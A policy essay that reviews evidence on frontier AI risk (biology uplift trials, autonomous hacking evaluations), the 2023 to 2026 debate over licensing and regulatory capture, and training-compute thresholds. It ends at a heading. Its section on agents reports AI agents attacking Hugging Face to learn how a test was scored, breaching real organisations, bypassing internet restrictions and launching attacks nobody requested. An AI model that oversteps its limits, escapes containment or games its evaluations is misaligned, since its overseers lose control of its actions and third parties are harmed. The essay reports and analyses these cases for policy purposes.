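Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models help novices with hands-on laboratory work. In the summer of 2025 they recruited people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of building a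 virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that is common in gene therapy and not known to cause disease. Staff gave participants safety training and a well-equipped laboratory but no instruction in the procedures. The people who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so, and five of the 76 without. So few people succeeded that this is very weak evidence that models don't help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

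The other results suggest some benefit. In the task of growing human cells, 69% of the people with models succeeded, against 55% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, more people with models than without reached that step. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduces the chance of success, to 2.62.

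The participants' experiences help explain why the benefit was so small. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but on tasks that involved genetic sequences they often made mistakes that novices were poorly equipped to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because a manual skill is easier to learn by watching someone do it. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The group with models lost some of its confidence in them over the eight weeks, while the group without models became more convinced that it was missing out.

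The trial could understate the danger, because participants had only four hours of training in using the models and later models are stronger. It could overstate the danger, because a real attacker would have to obtain the equipment and materials that the trial provided. The tasks were also separate exercises, some of them simplified, and nobody had to combine them into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate.

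In Anthropic's trial, Claude Opus 4 raised scores on written answers by a factor of about 2.5. Hong's participants had access to the same model and other leading ones, but the models gave them between no benefit and a modest one in the laboratory. The two studies differ in their tasks and participants, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the contrast is a good reason to distrust estimates of danger based only on written answers.

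The same doubt applies to *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which uses examples of what models can do to argue that existing models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. Hong's trial shows that good guidance is not enough for most beginners, but it does not refute this argument. Its participants were novices following an assignment, and a determined person with some training might get much more from the same answers.

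Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, but developers have become more worried in their assessments. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. This warning concerns capable groups, whereas the 2023 fear was mainly about untrained individuals.

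The 2023 forecast remains unconfirmed for biology. The evidence makes it unlikely that the chatbots of 2025 turned ordinary people into weapon makers, but it is consistent with a moderate effect, especially on people with some skill. A moderate effect could still matter, because one successful attack might kill a very large number of people. That justifies testing new models and repeating the laboratory trials as models improve, but a strict licensing system would be much harder to justify on this evidence alone.

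### Hacking

Hacking is easier to test, because a test network can closely resemble a real one and a model can do the entire job by itself. AISI has tested models' hacking ability since 2023 and has had to make its tests harder as the models improved. The simplest kind is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, solved 73% of AISI's expert-level exercises of this kind.

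A more realistic test is a simulated company network that AISI calls "The Last Ones". A model must complete 32 steps to get from first access to full control. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished in three of ten. In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in six of ten. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no model had managed before, in three of ten attempts.

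With only ten attempts, the improvement from three to six could be partly luck. The first successes on each network are more informative than the exact rates. AISI also concluded from the newer version that a developer can change what a model can do without announcing a new model, which supports the 2023 argument about surprises. A regulator who tests a model only at launch could miss such a change.

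The biggest limitation is that the simulations had no active defenders or security monitoring, as The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* notes, so they don't show whether the model could do the same against a well-run company. But many real organisations also have weak security and no overnight monitoring. AISI has started to build tests with active defences, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

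Sceptics have also accused Anthropic of exaggeration. When it announced Mythos Preview, the company considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports one reply, that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks and no catastrophe followed its launch. This is a fair argument against treating Mythos as unique, but a weaker one against worrying about either model, because companies put safeguards on the models they sell, criminals take time to adopt new tools, and a few months without a catastrophe are weak evidence of safety.

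These tests measure what a model can do alone and, unlike the biology studies, have no comparison group. Expert hackers could already take over badly defended networks, so for them a model mostly makes the work faster and cheaper. The effect is much larger for someone who couldn't have done it at all. Defenders gain as well. Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023 that finding software flaws automatically might help defence more than attack, provided that defenders fix the flaws before attackers exploit them. The speed of GLM-5.3 with the Firefox fixes suggests that this condition is hard to meet.

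OpenAI's own danger ratings rose quickly during 2026. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks, has a "High" and a "Critical" level for hacking. As a precaution, the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model, and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full capability.

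OpenAI's rating is the company's judgment of its own product, and a reputation for danger can be good advertising. But the rating is broadly in line with what a government institute had found in independent tests of other models. It also had a commercial downside for OpenAI, since it restricted what most customers could buy.

The 2023 forecast has held up much better for hacking than for biology. Leading models can take over weakly defended networks without human help, and one developer says its model has reached the highest danger level it defines. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, as AISI estimated in July, people will be able to download a model similar to Mythos Preview by around the end of 2026. How well such models would do against strong defences remains uncertain.

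### Agents that went beyond their instructions

Some of the evidence from 2026 comes from accidents involving AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out tasks over many steps. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being told to. The agents were taking part in a hacking test that OpenAI believed it had sealed off from the outside world.

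METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. According to METR, their main motive seems to have been to understand how the test was scored. That is much closer to cheating in an exam than to a plan for taking power. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) shows that the company did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July.

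On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during hacking tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). This happened partly because Anthropic had set up the tests incorrectly. In September it disclosed a fourth case. The same month an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused other work in which its most capable models use tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

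Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested a version of it in a simulated environment with OpenAI's hacking safeguards turned off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested on targets outside its assignment, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. AISI counted completed attacks, so the newer model may have scored higher because it is better at hacking, rather than more willing to exceed its instructions.

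These incidents are a limited kind of "loss of control", a term people use for several different things. The agents exceeded their instructions and, in some cases, got out of environments meant to contain them. The developers were able to shut them down once they knew what was happening. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that a model has escaped human control in any lasting way or pursued a long-term plan against its developer. Evading human control through sustained deception, which was on the 2023 list, remains mostly a forecast.

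The incidents support a central part of the case for regulating developers. All of them happened during training or testing, and some involved models that no customer could yet use. Rules on how banks or hospitals use AI would not have covered these incidents, and neither would rules that apply only once a model is released. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test and had to discover the attack for itself. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is becoming weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

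## Who argued for frontier oversight in 2023, and whom it would have served

None of those accidents had happened by 2023, and there was still little evidence on hacking or biology, but proposals to watch the leading developers spread quickly. The essay *AI Regulation* assesses the four policies that dominated the American debate: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. A government could apply any of them to particular uses of AI instead of to the most capable models, but targeting the models appealed partly for political reasons.

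### Why politicians took it up

The timing suggests that the calls for oversight were a response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and to GPT-4. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records Senator Josh Hawley telling the May hearing that it could not have taken place a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". Earlier that month, Altman and other chief executives had gone to the White House to discuss public concerns (O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*).

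Shock was only one reason so many senators wanted an agency. Several also regretted how Congress had treated social media. Senator Dick Durbin said that Congress had shielded online platforms from liability and given them room to grow, and that he wasn't happy with the outcome. The senators also doubted they could write detailed rules themselves. John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might regulate it enthusiastically anyway. Peter Welch had concluded that Congress could never keep up with technology and needed an agency that could.

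Researchers and companies also had proposals ready. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked at the hearing what a law should cover, Altman suggested a threshold based on computing power or, preferably, on capabilities such as helping to create new biological agents. Anderljung and colleagues published a much fuller version of the idea two months later, which suggests that people in and around the companies had been working on the problem for some time. It is hard to tell how much they influenced the senators.

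The small number of leading developers also helped the case for oversight, because, as Altman told Senator Cory Booker, it made them easier to watch. Booker had asked because he found the concentration of power in the industry terrifying, so the same concentration that made oversight practical also made people suspicious of it. Altman wanted regulatory pressure on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and not on startups, researchers or open-source projects, a position a senator could support without angering thousands of small software companies.

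The security argument appealed to both American parties and, at the Bletchley summit, to both the United States and China. But it could also be used against oversight. When asked about the risks of a regulatory agency, Altman said it might slow American industry so much that China moved ahead. Two years later, this had become the main argument in Washington.

Oversight was endorsed in speeches more than it was enacted in law. Congress had still not passed a federal framework for AI when OpenAI called for binding rules in September 2026, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The industry had never been united either. Axios reported several companies' positions in July 2023.

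| Company | Its business at the time | Position on licensing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sold access to closed models | In favour |
| Microsoft | Invested in OpenAI and ran data centres | In favour, through a new agency |
| Google | Built its own closed frontier models | Preferred existing agencies |
| IBM | Sold AI to other businesses | Called it "an enormous obstacle"; preferred existing agencies |
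| Stability AI | Published open models | Hesitant |
| Meta | Was preparing to release LLaMA for commercial use | None |

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency ends up serving the industry it regulates. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting it in a post of 29 October 2023, which DailyAI reproduced. He feared that a few companies in China and on the American West Coast would end up controlling "people's entire digital diet". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, had made the same charge in June, in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They expected licensed companies to gain even more influence over policy, and thought these companies could dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders.

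LeCun's employer, Meta, also had an interest, since it relied on open models, as The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* points out. Most of the positions in the table suit the company that held them. Google is harder for the capture theory to explain, because it had about as much to gain as OpenAI from keeping out new rivals but did not ask for licences.

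A licence could have protected the leading companies whatever their motives for proposing it. The usual reply, that a threshold exempts small firms, holds for a startup that builds products on somebody else's model but not for a well-funded challenger that wants to cross the threshold. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made this point in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to Anderljung and colleagues. He argued that a newcomer would need permission before building anything as good as the best existing model.

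Howard put the price of training a frontier model at about $100 million, so a serious challenger could probably afford the lawyers and the testing. Delay would hurt it more, because if approval took a year, the companies already on the market would not have to compete with it during that year. But a slow agency would also delay those companies' next models, which would need approval too. How much the rules protected them would depend on details that the 2023 proposals mostly left open, such as deadlines and who writes the tests.

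Howard worried mainly that regulation would concentrate power in AI companies. He argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as no manufacturer can build a computer that can't be used for blackmail. A regulator who insists on safety will therefore let the public use only a restricted service, like ChatGPT, while people inside the company keep the full model. If AI becomes extremely powerful, those insiders will too, and everyone else who wants power will try to steal a copy, pay for their own or get a job at one of the companies. Howard preferred to publish the models and rely on the large majority of people who would use them to create and protect.

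Developers were already selling restricted access to their models before anybody proposed a licence, because it was good business. Licensing would not have created the gap Howard describes, though it might have made the gap permanent. His alternative also depends on defenders acting in time. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox suggest that having more defenders isn't enough if users install fixes too slowly.

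Howard also argued that developing a model cannot be harmful in itself, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. This is hard to maintain given the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a developer's own test. Someone could call the test a "use", but then rules about uses would have to cover tests inside the developer's laboratory, and Howard wanted to keep regulators out of development.

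### Open models

Axios reported that some people expected a licensing system to hurt open models first. A licence requires someone to be responsible for the model, and nobody controls an open model once others have copied and modified it. Ben Brooks, who ran public policy at Stability AI, said the company could be transparent about a model's risks but couldn't know exactly how the wider community would use it.

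An exemption for less capable models would have solved most of this in 2023, but it solves much less now that the best open-weight models trail the closed ones by months. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal faces this difficulty. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, says that frontier rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name", since most open models compete on cost and control. He also expects open models to approach today's frontier.

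Legislators who promise to leave open models alone still have to choose between a fixed capability threshold and one that rises with the frontier. Open models will soon reach a fixed threshold, and their developers will then face the full requirements. A rising threshold will eventually exempt open models that have today's most dangerous abilities.

### Could anyone enforce a licence?

Narayanan and Kapoor thought licensing would fail, even if well-intentioned, because malicious developers would not apply. Like Toner later, they also expected falling training costs to make monitoring data centres ineffective. Between 2012 and 2019, training an image-recognition system to the same standard became 44 times cheaper. Their newest example was Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, which took 384 chips and 60 days to train. That would cost $0.8 million to $2.3 million at the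 cloud prices they cite, but they estimated less than $1 million because bulk buyers pay lower rates.

Falcon was well behind GPT-4, so its price shows the cost of following the leaders rather than matching them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that licensing the most powerful models would delay the spread of a capability by a few years at most. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to the "Orwellian" surveillance this would require and doubted that China would follow the same rules, according to the institute's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*.

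The enforcement objection partly conflicts with the worry about concentration, because the more developers evade the licence, the less it protects established companies. Both problems can still occur together, since law-abiding companies might stay out of the market while criminals and foreign developers carry on. A few years' delay would be a good result for anyone who, like Toner, wants time to prepare.

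### Present harms

Other critics thought that talk of catastrophe drew attention away from people AI was already hurting. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, called much of the extinction talk "more rhetoric than grounded analysis", according to the institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence looms over surging* (2023). LeCun complained that hypothetical dangers diverted attention from the exploitation of workers and the theft of data, as reported in Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023).

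The May hearing is a reasonable place to look for this effect, since it did much to spread the licensing idea. Much of it was about present harms. Blumenthal opened with housing discrimination, voice-cloning fraud and the harassment of women, and said his biggest nightmare was the loss of jobs. Amy Klobuchar had got ChatGPT to write a tweet directing voters to a fake polling place. Marsha Blackburn asked who would pay songwriters, and Alex Padilla asked about people who don't speak English. O'Brien reported that federal agencies were also promising to act against AI products that broke civil-rights and consumer-protection law.

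Senators can discuss a problem without acting on it. Christopher Coons told the hearing that existing agencies lacked money and legal powers, and that Congress had failed to pass a data privacy law even though the industry had asked for one. That failure predated the debate about frontier models, so the debate can't have caused it. Research money or journalists' attention may still have shifted towards extreme risks, but a hearing wouldn't show this.

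The critics have a stronger argument about what a frontier law would leave out. A small image generator can produce fake sexual pictures of a real person, and a simple hiring program can discriminate, even though both are far below any threshold such a law would set. Brookings, a Washington think tank, warned in 2023 that licensing would be especially inadequate if it covered only efforts above a certain scale.

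Governments can work on short-term and long-term safety together, as Marcus urged the senators to do. The distraction argument is therefore a weak reason to oppose a frontier law, though a good reason to do more than pass one. Some measures serve both purposes. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* recommends reports of harmful incidents and outside audits under government supervision, which would let officials learn about risks and check companies' claims without hiring many more people. In 2026 California's legislature passed one bill to protect children who use companion chatbots and another on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

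### What the companies asked for later

Paul Barrett of New York University expected the industry's enthusiasm for regulation to fade. He told Axios in July 2023 that once legislators introduced actual bills, companies would find something not quite right with each one. By March 2025, companies had shifted their message to Washington from "begging for regulation" to growth and beating China, according to Axios (2025).

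Altman testified to the Senate again on 8 May 2025, when Republicans controlled it. According to Tech Brew (2025), he said that requiring government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous". When a senator asked whether the US standards agency should at least set standards for AI, Altman answered, "I don't think we need it," but added that it could help. *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) also quotes him asking for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

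If Altman had wanted licences mainly to shut out competitors, he had no obvious reason to stop supporting them. But his stated reason should still have applied too, since he said in 2023 that licences were for the more powerful models to come, and by 2025 models were more powerful. According to thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the policy researcher Peter Wildeford guessed that Altman was doing his best for his business and going along with the mood. That explains the change better than either a scheme to capture the regulator or a steady concern about safety. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, had opened the hearing by calling companies that supported oversight foolish.

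The mood changed again in 2026, although in May Lehane was still saying that the companies needed "light regs", as Axios (2026) summarised it. Google, which had preferred existing agencies in 2023, now wanted a separate body for frontier models. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Walker (2026) describes an organisation that the industry would back and the federal government would oversee, and that would set safety standards and verify voluntary audits. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy reported that in July Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers largely police themselves under government supervision. A Brookings commentary called this "obviously self-serving" but said that such standards could still serve the public. Capture seems a more direct danger here than under the agency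 Altman originally proposed, since the industry would help to run the body that judges it.

On 9 September OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules. Lehane wanted common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and compulsory incident reports, but he did not mention licences. The rules would apply only to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories". Critics close to the White House replied that the companies wanted to protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. This objection is weak because the rules would exempt smaller competitors, though it might apply to a company just below the threshold.

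OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, some of which it had earlier lobbied against. It said a recent jump in capabilities had changed its mind. But the legislature had already passed all four, and the governor signed two that same day, so the endorsements came too late to help much. The Business Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave both companies a reason to look responsible after a summer of accidents. Support for a federal bill that Congress might defeat would be better evidence that OpenAI had changed its mind.

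Some employees of AI companies went further. In July, they published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Thousands signed it, according to *The Perils of Pausing AI* in the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet. The letter asks for the means to slow down, rather than for an immediate pause like the one in the 2023 letter. The Free Beacon argued that such restraint would let other countries overtake America's leading companies.

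On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside the companies, the industry to coordinate its pace, and governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman agreed with him and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

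Regulatory capture is a poor explanation for a company wanting to slow down alone. With open-weight models only months behind, a leading company that stopped for a year could lose its whole advantage. A slowdown that bound everyone would suit the leaders much better, because they would keep their positions and spend less on the race. So it's unsurprising that Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whether or not others did, but left the pace of development to coordination. Its reasons need not have been cynical, since one company's pause would do little to slow the technology.

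### Public opinion in late 2026

American voters were more consistent than the companies, at least on the broad question of whether to regulate AI safety. Lawfare reports that 80% of US adults want the government to do so even if that slows progress. After the midterm elections in November, Wiblin, a podcast host who wants AI development to slow down, gave a similar figure and said that support among Republicans was almost as high. He also said that 67% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, but he did not name the pollsters.

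These answers don't show that people want licences or computing thresholds, because someone who supports "safety rules" may be thinking of children's chatbots or their own job. City Journal cites an Ipsos poll in which most Democrats and most Republicans could not say which party had the better plan for AI. Wiblin thought AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the swing against the Republicans, who lost heavily.

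Wiblin names Hawley, Kennedy and Blackburn, all of whom questioned Altman in May 2023, among the Republican senators pushing for action. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs to pass the Senate. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 House members. Wiblin doubts a strong bill could get that many votes without another shock at least as great as the attack on Hugging Face.

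## How monitoring by training compute works

If Congress ever passes a frontier AI law, the law will have to define which developers it covers before anyone knows what their next models can do. Testing finished models does not solve this problem, because someone could steal a model during training, and the accidents of 2026 happened during training or testing. In 2023 and 2024, officials in Washington and Brussels chose training compute as their measure, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

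Heim and Koessler (2024), two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, give the fullest defence of that choice in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue mainly that compute tracks capability. Prediction error falls smoothly as developers add compute, a pattern known as a scaling law, and models with lower error tend to do better at practical tasks. Compute is also convenient to measure. Developers plan large training runs carefully because they are expensive, so they know the approximate total in advance, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the training data or the model's design. A high threshold also leaves out most universities and startups, since they cannot afford to reach it.

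Heim and Koessler admit that compute is only a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. Risk also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well society can defend itself, which training compute doesn't measure.

### Counting the operations

The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. The difference is like that between the distance a car has travelled and its speed, and the thresholds for models are about distance. The formula is:

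total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that it achieves in practice. It is well below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and other chips.

Suppose a company has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and runs them at 40% utilisation. Together they perform 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second. To reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the US executive order, they need 10²⁶ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁸) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days. With 100,000 chips, the same run would take 29 days.

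The example run uses about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $125 million at the $1.80 per hour that Heim and Koessler assume for renting a leading chip of the time. Their own estimate for 10²⁶ operations is about $70 million, which implies that they assume each chip does more useful work per hour than in the example. Neither figure includes salaries or the experiments that come before the main run.

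A developer can also estimate the total from the model's size and the amount of training text. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would therefore need about 10²⁶ operations. An auditor could compare this estimate with the cloud company's records and question any large difference.

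### What Executive Order 14110 required

President Biden signed the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The companies had to report, on an ongoing basis:

- any training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
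- who owned and held the model weights, and how they kept the weights secure
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response

A US standards agency was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on certain dangers, including a model's ability to help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, and copy itself.

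The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model focused on dangerous abilities, but a company cannot measure a model's abilities before training it. So until the Secretary wrote more detailed technical conditions, the reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The 20,000 chips in the example would reach the lower threshold in about three and a half hours.

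Separately, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The rule applied to clusters with a theoretical top speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, with all the machines in one data centre and connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. Reaching that speed would take 100,000 of the chips in the example, so the cluster of 20,000 chips would be exempt, even though it could train a reportable model in five months. From these reports, the government could learn who owned enough hardware to train such a model in about a month, whether or not they said they were planning to.

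The order did not require anyone to wait for approval, and a bad test result did not block a release. Heim and Koessler point out that it also did not strictly require companies to run red-team tests or secure their model weights. But a company that had to describe its precautions to the government would look irresponsible if it had none.

Biden imposed these duties without a new law from Congress by relying on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. For foreign customers, he used emergency economic powers instead. The order required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Foreign resellers would have to check their customers' identities, much as Microsoft had suggested in May.

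In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security turned the reporting duties into a draft regulation, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. It would have added AI to the bureau's existing surveys of American industry. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, companies would have reported every quarter on their plans for the following six months, and the bureau would then have sent them further questions. *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, by the law firm Steptoe, adds that "covered U.S. persons" would have had to answer those questions as well as file the reports. The draft kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models but raised the minimum network speed for clusters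 to 300 gigabits per second.

The regulation was still a draft when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Congress had never written the thresholds into law, so they lapsed with the order. They had hardly been used. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model that had officially reached 10²⁶ operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that two such models were on the market by April 2025.

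### Where the number came from

Anderljung and colleagues gave 10²⁶ as an example of a possible trigger in an appendix to their July 2023 paper, three months before the order. They estimated that such a run would cost nearly $100 million or more in computing alone. The order followed the same idea, though this does not prove that the White House took the number from the paper.

That summer, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Center for a New American Security held workshops with academics, campaigners and companies on how to define frontier AI. In their account of the workshops, Helen Toner, who worked at the Georgetown center, and Timothy Fist, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, distinguish two meanings of the term. The first covers models at or beyond the current cutting edge, so the models it includes change as the technology improves.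 The second covers any model above a certain level of danger, which over time would include many old and ordinary models. They thought the first was more practical, because governments mainly needed to learn about models that nobody yet understood.

The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations was just above the training compute of every model on the market. In 2024 the most capable models had used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was a round number that marked where untested models would begin, and nobody had measured a danger that starts at that level.

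A compute threshold goes out of date quickly. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, developers pass a threshold set at ten times the compute of their largest model in about 20 months. The order therefore required the Secretary of Commerce to update the conditions regularly.

### When less compute is enough

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute, through better data, designs and training methods. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds every year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations this year would need about 10²⁵ in two years. It would then fall below a fixed threshold without being any less dangerous.

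Hooker, the best-known critic of compute thresholds, collected evidence of this trend in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). On a public leaderboard of open models, the best scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon, with 180 billion. These comparisons show that a bigger model is not always better. They are weaker evidence about training compute, because they count only parameters, and a small model trained on a very large amount of text can use more compute than its size suggests.

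Run-time computation is a bigger difficulty. A developer can have a model reason at length before it answers, or produce many answers and choose the best. Neither adds to the training total, except for any training that teaches the model to do it. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests as an illustration, not a measurement, that a capability needing 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once might need only 10²⁴ in one that spends more computation on each answer. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that changes made after the main training run can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. They suggest setting thresholds about ten times lower to allow for future improvements of this kind, but do not expect such improvements to let a model skip several generations.

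Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher", also weakens the link between compute and capability. The student may be nearly as capable as the teacher but stay below a compute threshold that the teacher exceeds. This loophole is not fully reliable, because European officials can also classify a model by its benchmark results, as the law firm Fenwick notes in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*. Under a recital in the EU's AI Act, which explains how to read the law, the compute that a developer uses to generate synthetic training data also counts toward the threshold. The recital does not make clear whether compute that someone else used to train the teacher counts too.

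GPT-5 is the most awkward case for the thresholds. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier, even though GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI apparently got better results from extra training in reasoning than from another increase in the size of the main training run. If the estimate is right, one of the most important AI products of 2025 may have stayed below 10²⁶ operations. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that frontier language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. That claim was reasonable before GPT-5 but is no longer strictly true.

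Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 with an estimated eleventh of its compute. Even if GPT-5 took 10²⁶ operations, Kimi K2.5 would have taken about 9 × 10²⁴, below both the European and American thresholds. The estimate is uncertain, but a compute threshold that can miss a model about as capable as the previous year's leader is a poor way to control a fixed level of capability.

Some researchers want to count run-time compute too. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including it in any measure of a model's performance. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests adding up all the compute used in development and deployment, with cloud companies responsible for tracking it. But this total could reflect a model's popularity rather than its danger. A homework helper with 100 million users may use far more compute than a few agents attacking a power company.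 The developer also can't know the total before release, so the measure would lose one of the main advantages of training compute. A limit on how much compute a customer can use on one task might work better, though somebody could split the task between several accounts.

It would be easier to count all the training a developer does before release, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its successes. The AI Act's recital takes this approach. Heim and Koessler advised against it in 2024 because fine-tuning usually used only about 1% as much compute as the main run, and because other companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly. The second reason still holds for those other companies. The first is now weaker for the original developer, because large-scale reinforcement learning has become a normal part of building a reasoning model.

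### Hooker's critique and the first filter

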